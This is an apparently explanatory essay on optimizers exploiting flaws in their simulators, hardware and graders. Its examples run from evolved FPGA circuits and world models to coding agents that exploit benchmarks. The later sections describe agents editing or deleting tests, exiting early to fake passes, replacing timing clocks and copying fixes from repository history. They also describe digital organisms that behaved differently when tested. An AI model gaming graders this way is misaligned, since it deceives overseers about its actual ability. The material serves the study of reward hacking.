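Competitors' programs can also be part of the machinery that determines a score. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. Its output units used an exponential function so it could select squares over a very wide range. Evolution favoured networks that opened with a move extremely far away.

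The move was legal because the board had no edge. But the opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Storing every square of a grid a million squares wide and a million high takes a trillion entries, or a terabyte at one byte each. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed just a few more bytes. The exploit therefore depended on how the opponents' software stored the board, and it did not make the network better at the game.

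#### Letting another program fight

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge tests cooperation in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate learning agent controlling each unit in an army. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about an early attempt to train such agents without extra rewards for intermediate steps. The rewards rose as they would in successful training, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in game AI then took over the units and fought competently.

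The agents won without learning to manoeuvre or coordinate, and their reward curve looked no different from one produced by real progress. The reward was an accurate enough measure of winning, but the researchers had assumed that the learning agents would do the fighting. They changed the boundary logic to stop the built-in AI from stepping in, and this repair placed the case among environmental flaws in Dharna and colleagues' classification.

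### A learned copy of Doom

A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to act as a simulator. Its errors come from gaps in the data and the limits of the network, so there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scenario from the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a very small controller (1,088 parameters) entirely inside this model. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 in the real game counts as solving the task.

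In early experiments, the controller moved so that the monsters never fired during some games. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Monsters in the actual game do not respond like this, so a player relying on the trick would soon die.

Ha and Schmidhuber trace the exploit partly to what the controller could observe. The prediction network is recurrent, so it carries an internal memory, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Its prediction of whether a fireball appears depends on this state and on the controller's latest action, which also changes the state. Because the controller received the hidden state as an input, it could respond to values that came before a fireball and choose actions that moved the state towards values for which the network predicted none. A player who saw only the screen would have had to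 infer the state from images. Ha and Schmidhuber compare the controller's access to seeing all of a game engine's memory.

The exploit was easier because the model had learned from random play. Its predictions are least trustworthy in situations that random play rarely produces, and a controller with a consistent strategy can reach those situations.

Hiding the internal state would have made it harder for the controller to manipulate the simulation, but it would also have removed useful information about what is likely to happen next. In a car-racing task from the same paper, a controller that saw only the current compressed image averaged 632 points on the real track, while one that also saw the internal state averaged 906.

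Ha and Schmidhuber instead made the simulation more random. Their network gives probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the program samples among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 games of real Doom.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
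| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers came close to a perfect score in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. The flaw at the lowest temperature was different from the vanishing fireballs. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so any controller would have scored very well.

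Raising the temperature makes the simulation more random, which brings the fireballs back. It also disrupts exploits that need a precise sequence of predictions, because the same actions no longer produce the same hidden states. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher there than in training. At 1.30, the simulation was so difficult that the average real score fell, though scores varied less from game to game.

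Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to choose the best temperature. Added randomness also does not correct an error that appears in every future the model samples, such as a monster it consistently leaves out.

### Newer world models

By 2026, researchers were training far more capable agents in learned worlds. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft player inside a video model learned largely from recorded play. According to the survey, errors compound in such systems because the agent's policy determines which situations the model has to predict, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

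Many of these methods also search more directly than Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary algorithm did. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same main title as their paper, describes how training can pass gradients backwards through simulated sequences of events. The function that the training software differentiates includes the world model's mistaken predictions, whereas backpropagation misses rounding errors. If a small change of action would make the model wrongly predict a higher reward, the gradient points towards that change.

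#### How far a model can be trusted

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a precise definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in the real environment, with later rewards counting for less, and let Ĵ(π) be the same quantity in the model. The model is exploitable if two policies, π and π′, exist for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

An optimizer that relies on the model can then switch from the better policy to the worse one and register an improvement.

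The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the optimizer can choose from a large, continuous set of policies. If the optimizer can smoothly adjust the probability of each action, and J and Ĵ increase in different directions at some policy, then some small adjustment to that policy raises Ĵ and lowers J. The directions can agree everywhere only if the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does, which an imperfect model rarely will, or if either J or Ĵ gives every policy the same value.

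Limiting the optimizer to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety either. With such a list, under mild conditions, a reward function always has an imperfect but useful substitute that never reverses the ranking of two policies. The paper gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim about world models.

These results concern whether a harmful pair of policies exists. They don't show whether an optimizer will find it or how much reward it would lose, and a reversal between two almost equally good policies counts as much as a disastrous one. The paper therefore also defines a weaker form of safety that tolerates small losses, and derives a planning horizon within which a model meets it.

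A simple calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose that, at every step, the imagined next state can differ from the real one with a probability of at most δ. After t steps, the chance that the two histories have separated is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ

If δ is 1%, this limit is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. But δ has to hold for every situation the policy can reach, including those missing from the training data, so a low average error on recorded examples isn't enough to establish it.

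#### Short plans and fresh data

*Dream-MPC* (2026) offers evidence that short plans can limit exploitation. Its planner uses gradients to find actions with high predicted reward over a short horizon, and it replans from the real situation at every step. On Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns were close across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper gives the short horizon as a probable reason and says replanning may also help. The learned model generally estimated rewards well, but models of other environments may be less accurate. The paper also recommends combining several models, since their disagreement can reveal where a prediction is uncertain.

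Training a policy in imagination lacks the same regular correction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a planner uses predictions to select its next action, whereas training in imagination passes prediction errors into the policy. A policy that has learned a mistake will repeat it until further training removes it.

One remedy is to keep updating the world model with the policy's experience. According to the survey of video models, a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits. DayDreamer, a system for physical robots, collects new data with its latest policy during training. World-VLA-Loop, which trains policies that turn images and instructions into robot movements, uses the updated policy's behaviour to revise the world model. New data can correct a flaw once the policy has reached it, but the next version of the policy may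 find another.

Errors that favour no particular behaviour do less harm. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, a standard training method, with a learned reward that contains random noise. If the noise averages to zero, it leaves the expected direction of training unchanged, and running more imagined episodes reduces its effect. More episodes do not remove a consistent error. If the model always overrates a certain action, they make training favour that action more reliably.

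#### When extra planning makes things worse

Planning with a learned model can also fail without clear evidence of exploitation. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a robot controller that proposes actions and predicts their consequences and value. They compared eight candidate actions from saved points in simulated household tasks. Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value succeeded 1.66 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

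The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.97 to −0.31 points. A predictor with no information should match random choice, so the result suggests the errors tended to favour worse actions. But much of the shortfall came from one task, turning on a stove, and the experiment did not isolate the cause. There was also little to gain from choosing well, because all eight candidates had the same outcome in 82% of the situations.

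Liu and colleagues found a separate fault in the conventional simulator that ran the tasks. It sometimes replaced the camera image with a three-by-three mosaic of tiles, without reporting an error. This was rare in the official benchmark, where the controller acts directly, but the extra computation of heavy planning made it much more common, even though no search process had selected for the corrupted images. Someone comparing success rates could therefore have blamed the planner for failures caused by the simulator. The team released a fix and a program that detects the corruption.

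## Circuits evolved on real hardware

Testing circuits on real hardware avoids the errors a simulator can introduce. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex ran evolutionary algorithms on physical circuits and scored each candidate by measuring what it did. The scores reflected real physics, but some of the evolved circuits worked in ways that engineers' simplified models of that physics leave out.

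### A chip that a computer can rewire

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit changes when a computer writes new data to its memory. Adrian Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each wired to its four neighbours. A cell can compute any Boolean function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and can also pass a signal from one neighbour to another. Bits in the memory set each cell's function and the routes of its inputs and outputs. Every connection runs in one direction, so two outputs can never be wired together, and an evolutionary algorithm can try any setting of the bits without damaging the chip.

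Treating a cell as a logic gate is an approximation. A gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low, which designers read as 1 and 0. On the way, the output passes through every voltage in between, and designers follow rules that stop these voltages from mattering. The main rule is that a signal may loop back and affect its own source only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, by which time every gate has settled. A chip with no faults can still depart from Boolean logic if its user ignores these rules.

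### Telling two tones apart

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment that dropped the usual design rules. The circuit, confined to a 10×10-cell corner of the chip, had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock and no external components for measuring time, and a cell responds in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

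Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell, which allows about 10⁵⁴² settings. The algorithm kept a population of 50 strings for 5,000 generations, so it tested at most 250,000 settings. It copied the best string of each generation unchanged into the next and produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

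To score a candidate, the computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz tones)|

Because of the absolute value, either tone could produce the high output. In earlier attempts, the score had depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Those attempts failed, probably because small improvements earned no credit.

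The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but Thompson needed that difference to stop circuits from exploiting his measuring equipment. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two square waves. With equal constants, a circuit that just copied its input to its output earned a small positive score, and evolution could not progress beyond such circuits. He set the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

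The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was basically copying the input. By generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms in between. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change after that. The run took two to three weeks, most of it spent on the five-second tests.

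### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then worked out which parts of the final circuit mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. Next, a program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. This built up the largest set of cells that could all be clamped at once without lowering the score.

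Some cells had effects too small for a single test to detect, but clamping several of them together caused a noticeable loss. For these cells, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

The circuit used 32 cells. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson clamped them. He suggested that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

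Popular accounts exaggerate the role of these cells. *Creatures from Primordial Silicon* (Davidson, *New Scientist*, 1997) counts 32 essential cells and "a further five" unconnected ones, and reports that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five. *On the Origin of Circuits* (Damn Interesting, 2007) gives a total of 37 cells. It says that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart, and that magnetic fields were the most likely reason.

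Thompson's own paper gives 32 as the number of cells in use, which most naturally includes the unwired ones. Clamping an unwired cell in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. No neighbour used that cell's own output, but two active connections ran through it. Thompson suggests power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms but does not choose between them.

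### How the circuit measured time

According to Davidson, Thompson at first believed that feedback loops made delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original. Later measurements cast doubt on this explanation. The circuit responded to the length of each high pulse in the square wave, which is 0.5 milliseconds for the slow tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the fast one. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the gates settled into fixed states and showed no activity for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output had taken the right value for the pulse's length.

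Some physical quantity outside the logic must therefore have changed during the pulse. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes it as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of a chip's conductors to store charge. If charge slowly built up or leaked away while the input was high, the amount left at the end would depend on the pulse's length.

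The rest of the mechanism is better understood. When the pulse ended, one group of cells began to oscillate, and the start of this oscillation depended on the pulse's length. Two other groups turned the difference into a steady high or low output. They depended on exact delays in the signals between the groups. The unwired cells lay on or beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had an effect similar to disturbing the cells, so the cells probably fine-tuned the timing.

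The stored charge remains a guess. A simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, and so did a copy built from separate chips. Tests ruled out several other explanations, including pulses too short to observe directly and heat generated by the circuit. They also made long-term failure seem unlikely, since every high pulse returned the gates to the same fixed state.

### Other temperatures and other chips

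During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case varied by about 5 °C either side of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that 10 °C range. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit deteriorated gradually outside the original range. At 43 °C the output occasionally dropped to 0 volts during the fast tone, and at 23.5 °C it occasionally rose to 5 volts during the slow one. Davidson gives −20 °C to 80 °C as the typical operating range for conventional microprocessors.

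To test whether the circuit also depended on its particular piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10×10 region of the same chip. The score of the previously fittest circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been fittest in the new region again lost some of its score, but another one worked perfectly.

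Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, nevertheless states that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. The two accounts may be compatible. The score depends on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, which is 5 volts for a perfect circuit. An output that was wrong for 7% of the time during one tone would reduce that difference only to 4.65 volts, but a device that needed a steady signal could not use such a circuit. Thompson's paper reports no test on a second chip, though a later test on one found degraded performance.

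#### Evolving on ten chips at once

Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips of the same type, chosen from separate batches to maximize their differences. Heat pumps would keep the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary too. Each candidate would run on all the chips at once and be scored on its performance under all the conditions. A quirk of one chip would then help in only one test out of ten. An analogue effect common to all the chips could still contribute to the score, but other chips of that type would have it too.

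Thompson warned that the proposal might not succeed, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions. Layzell thought it was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits that worked over a wide temperature range, but worried it would restrict the physical effects evolution could use.

Conventional engineers face a similar tradeoff between simplicity and reliability. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose amplification factor can be anywhere from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the exact value for one transistor can build an amplifier around it with only two resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. A design that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components.

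Thompson later tried a smaller version of his plan. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, report that he took the final population from the tone experiment and continued its evolution on five chips. He held them at the extremes of conditions such as temperature, power supply and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. That is encouraging, but five chips are a small sample of the variation between batches.

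#### The experiment on modern chips

Work of this kind largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued its XC6200 series. Manufacturers no longer published the format of the configuration data, so researchers could not control individual cells. The work became possible again after engineers worked out the format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first measured how much FPGA chips of the same model differ. They loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. Designers of clocked circuits can ignore such differences, but an unclocked circuit may depend on them.

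They then repeated one of Thompson's earlier experiments by evolving an oscillator on 96 blocks of one chip, with no clock. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses a microcontroller counted in one second. This formula rewarded the right number of pulses, however they were spaced. The best circuit reached the target, but its pulses came at irregular intervals and the count later drifted by up to 100 per second.

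When Whitley and colleagues loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other chips, two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. The oscillator depended more strongly on one chip than Thompson found when he moved his circuit between regions. But the two experiments used different chips and tasks, and a finished oscillator may be more sensitive than a circuit with a wide margin between two tones. At the time of the paper, the team was still working to recreate the tone discriminator.

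### An oscillator experiment that produced radios

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard because the inside of an FPGA is hard to probe. The motherboard is a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches into which a researcher can plug transistors or other components. A computer sets the switches, which determine how the components connect.

Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator on this board from ten transistors. The target was 25 kHz. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor, but this one had to work without capacitors. Transistors seldom oscillate when connected at random, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation went nowhere. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if that signal was noise. The score was

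a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. Each measurement used 20 samples taken over two milliseconds. If the frequency was 60 Hz or lower, the score was just a.

The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz. Layzell had foreseen one way a circuit could pick up a signal from its surroundings instead of generating its own.

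Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. These were the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target frequency. Nobody could establish exactly how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulated circuit that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

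Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Over a longer sample, the fluctuations would probably have lowered their scores.

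A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which served as the input because its resistance was at least 100 million ohms. The switch was supposed to do nothing while open. The high resistance also made many of the non-oscillating circuits sensitive to people. Their output voltage rose when someone's hand came close and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earthed object.

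These circuits exploited both the scoring formula and a signal from the computers in the room. The formula rewarded amplification, even of noise, and the computers' signal also resembled a steady oscillation.

#### Dependence on an oscilloscope

An earlier experiment on the motherboard aimed to evolve a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. In one run, Layzell started from a poor hand-made gate, and evolution tripled its score in 470 generations without using a second transistor, mainly by connecting switches in parallel. A closed switch on this board has a resistance of about 50 ohms, and two in parallel have a combined resistance of about 25. Evolution improved the gate by using the switches' resistance, which engineers ignore when they think of a switch as simply open or closed.

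A second run, which started from random circuits, produced a gate after about 2,500 generations. The gate behaved almost perfectly but had no connection to the 0-volt line, which it should have needed to work. Layzell found that current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope he was using to observe the output. The oscilloscope has a resistance of 10 million ohms, high enough that engineers normally ignore its effect on a circuit. When he unplugged it, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell also report that a simulated version of the circuit worked when a resistor took the oscilloscope's place, which confirms the explanation.

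This gate scored almost the same when Layzell swapped its transistors for others, but it failed on a bench without an oscilloscope.

#### The soldering iron

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell attribute this to tiny power disturbances that got through despite good laboratory supplies and extensive filtering.

After the computer loaded the circuit again, it worked with the iron either on or off. But it failed to oscillate if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading it, even though they ended in the same positions. Setting them in the original order apparently left some initial condition, such as a charge, that the oscillation needed, and the disturbance from the iron may have destroyed that condition.

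### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell use the radio to argue that a simulation limits in advance what evolution can use. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes its state. Programmers also include only the parts of the environment they consider relevant, since simulating everything would take too much computation. Evolution on the motherboard could use radio waves without anyone having to list them as a possible input, but a search in a simulator that doesn't model radio waves cannot produce a radio receiver, however long it runs.

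According to Bird and Layzell, such discoveries require a device in the physical world whose basic parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus. They know of only one earlier device that met these conditions, built by Gordon Pask in 1958. It consisted of electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution, where metal threads grew along the paths that carried the most current. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained one such device to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, and he grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

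The argument is convincing about new physical inputs, but it doesn't imply that a simulation's designer can predict what an optimizer will exploit. The code determines which effects can occur in a simulation, but the programmer may know only some of them. Sims wrote every rule his swimmers obeyed and still did not foresee that those rules would give them free energy.

Evolution can also exploit flaws in circuit simulators. Gordon and Bentley describe circuits that the computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues evolved in SPICE, a standard simulator, but could not build. One reason is that such simulators often permit extremely high currents. Conversely, circuits evolved on hardware can fail in simulation. A group led by Adrian Stoica addressed this by testing some candidates of each generation in a simulator and others on a chip, which favours designs that work in both.

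### Faulty parts and ignored physics

None of these circuits is known to have relied on a broken component. The chips and switches behaved as their manufacturing allowed, and the circuits used properties that every such part has, though the exact values vary. A part has a hardware fault only when it fails to do what its maker promises, for example when a memory bit always reads 0 or a processor sometimes adds incorrectly.

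An optimizer could in principle use a lasting fault just as it uses stray capacitance. Thompson (1995) makes this point in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* and describes an experiment that comes close to testing it. He had evolved an electronic controller that kept a two-wheeled robot away from the walls of its enclosure. The controller looked up its next action in 32 bits of memory. Thompson imitated a permanent fault by forcing one of those bits to the wrong value and then let evolution continue.

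Scores dropped sharply at first, but after ten generations the average and best scores had both returned to their previous levels. Thompson reports that the new controllers "tolerated rather than used" the faulty bit, although he expected that evolution could use a fault in other cases. The experiment therefore shows adaptation to an imitated fault, not exploitation of one. Later researchers pursued the same ability for spacecraft. One team evolved a circuit that worked despite a signal stuck at zero in a software model of an FPGA.

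Brief, random errors are harder to exploit than permanent ones. If a bit flips once and raises a candidate's score, the candidate's offspring inherit the design but not the flip. Layzell saw something similar while evolving his NOT gate. For about 2,000 generations, circuits occasionally scored higher than noise could explain, but did poorly when he retested them in the next generation. An algorithm that never retested its best candidate could keep such a circuit indefinitely.

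Checking a suspicious result on a second machine can therefore help identify its cause. If the score depends on a defect in one unit, it should disappear on a unit without that defect. If the score depends on physics that designers ignore, it may fall slightly, as in Thompson's second region of silicon, or collapse, as on two of the three chips that Whitley and colleagues tried. A failure to transfer therefore does not prove that the original hardware was faulty.

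## Tests, benchmarks and other grading programs

An optimizer can exploit a chip or a simulator without changing it. When the candidates are programs, they can also change the software that grades them. Evolutionary algorithms found this weakness through random mutation. AI agents can also read the grader's code, work out what it checks and look for stored answers.

### What an evaluation harness does

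A harness that grades code typically works like this:

1. It prepares a workspace with the files that the candidate needs.
2. It runs the candidate program, or lets an AI agent work until the agent stops or runs out of time.
3. It adds any hidden tests and runs them on the result.
4. It compares the outputs with the expected ones and sometimes measures the running time.
5. It converts the outcome into a score, often by reading a test report or an exit code. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success.

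Designers assume that a candidate can affect its score only through the quality of its work. This assumption fails if the candidate and the harness share too much of the same environment.

A grading program and the agent it grades often share files. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, runs its tests on the repository that the agent leaves behind. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, points out that a cheating agent controls this repository. If the tests or expected answers are in the same folder, the agent may be able to read, change or delete them.

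Some harnesses also load the candidate into their own process, so the two share memory and the candidate can redefine something the harness relies on. *Truthgate* mentions models that changed how the program compares two values. On benchmarks for GPU code, a candidate can replace the clock that times it.

A test program's exit code is unreliable if the candidate can end the program early and report success. A harness that looks only for failures then records a pass, because no checks have run and so none have failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of how models generalize from learned exploits, uses this exploit as an example.

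If the test inputs never change, a candidate can store the right answers or behave differently whenever it receives those inputs.

These flaws are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three AI models to look for ways to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them. The models could not see the grading code, but they found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. The grader ran a standard program to list them, and an agent passed by replacing that program with one that printed the expected text. Because the models were told to look for exploits, the 16% does not measure how often models exploit graders unprompted.

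### Programs that deleted the answers

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. Its score is usually the number of tests that a program passes.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored programs by how closely their output matched files of correct answers. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were obviously still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and without them the comparison code gave full marks to that candidate and the other programs.

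This exploit worked only because the programs could delete the answers and the grader treated a missing answer as a match. Correcting either mistake would have prevented it. The damage also spread further than in most of the earlier cases. Sims's twitching swimmers raised only their own scores, but here one program made its competitors' scores meaningless, so selection could no longer favor good repairs over bad ones.

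In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop any that ran out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping programs perform no computation, so they never reached the limit.

GenProg also exploited a gap in tests that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had written for a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. A better test would also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input.

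### Faulty graders and weak tests

Deleting the files and returning an empty list both gave broken programs perfect scores, but for different reasons. If the researchers reran the same tests on a clean machine with the answer files protected, the programs that had benefited from the missing files would fail. The program that returned an empty list would still pass, because an empty list satisfies the tests.

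Deleting the files was substrate exploitation, since the score depended on the grader malfunctioning. Returning an empty list was specification gaming, because the tests were the written objective and ran exactly as written. The sleeping programs were also specification gaming, because they actually used almost no processor time.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets programming problems in an environment where an agent can easily cheat by editing the test files or by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. Restoring the original test files undoes the edits, but a program with stored answers still passes unless it is tested on new inputs. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this second problem in long projects, such as writing a database or a JavaScript engine, by comparing the agent's scores on visible and hidden tests.

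Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, make a different distinction. They call any pass that does not reflect the intended ability "unearned", and count it as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it chose to do so, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in the wrong file, and the grader failed to notice. This showed a weakness in the grader, but there was no sign of an exploit. Knowingly taking advantage of a weak test would be a violation, so their violation rates include exploits of both faulty graders and weak tests.

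### Organisms that recognized the test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for room in a population. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the effect of these speed gains. Lehman and colleagues describe how he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate. His system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if its rate had risen.

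Replication rates levelled off, as the researcher expected, but later began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating when they appeared. The test therefore never registered their faster replication.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now used the random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped them up. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without revealing its speed, and could then use the task to replicate faster in the main environment.

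For his second repair, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer escape by behaving differently during a separate test, because he now measured the replication that spread its genes.

### Answers left in repository history

Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that programmers have already fixed. The designers copy a project's repository, return it to its state before the fix and give the agent a description of the bug. Hidden tests fail on the old code and pass on correctly repaired code.

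The official fix can easily remain in the copy that the agent receives. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that Git, the system most projects use to track changes, stores each saved state of a project as a commit. A branch is only a name that points to a commit. Returning a branch to an older commit moves the name but leaves the later commits, which may include the fix, in storage until Git clears them out.

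NIST, the US standards institute, reports that in 2025 users of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for quality, discovered that agents were finding information about later versions of the code in the commit history. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, then searched its old evaluation records and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits in some cases, though never the official fix for the bug it was working on.

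A copied fix is usually correct, so it passes the tests legitimately, but this doesn't show that the agent could have written it. The agent's score depends on the snapshot containing something that the designers believed they had removed, which makes this substrate exploitation. Copying would not work on a newly discovered bug, because no fix exists yet.

Changing benchmarks did not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Pro's original set-up also exposed the full history to agents.

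The software company Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the model retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. According to Luo and colleagues, it looked up the fix in the project's public source much more often than it searched the local history. Scores fell sharply when Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access.

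### How often agents exploit graders

In 2025, METR found a high rate of reward hacking on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks. The rate was 30.4% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, according to Luo and colleagues. It was far lower on METR's general tasks, possibly because agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. Earlier in 2025, METR had described models that modified tests or scoring code, or obtained an existing answer that the grader used to check their work.

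*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, found that o3 exploited the grader in all ten runs of a task to speed up a training program. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding an instruction that described more of the situation reduced the number to three in ten. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but ten runs on one task give only a rough estimate of its size.

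#### NIST's review of old records

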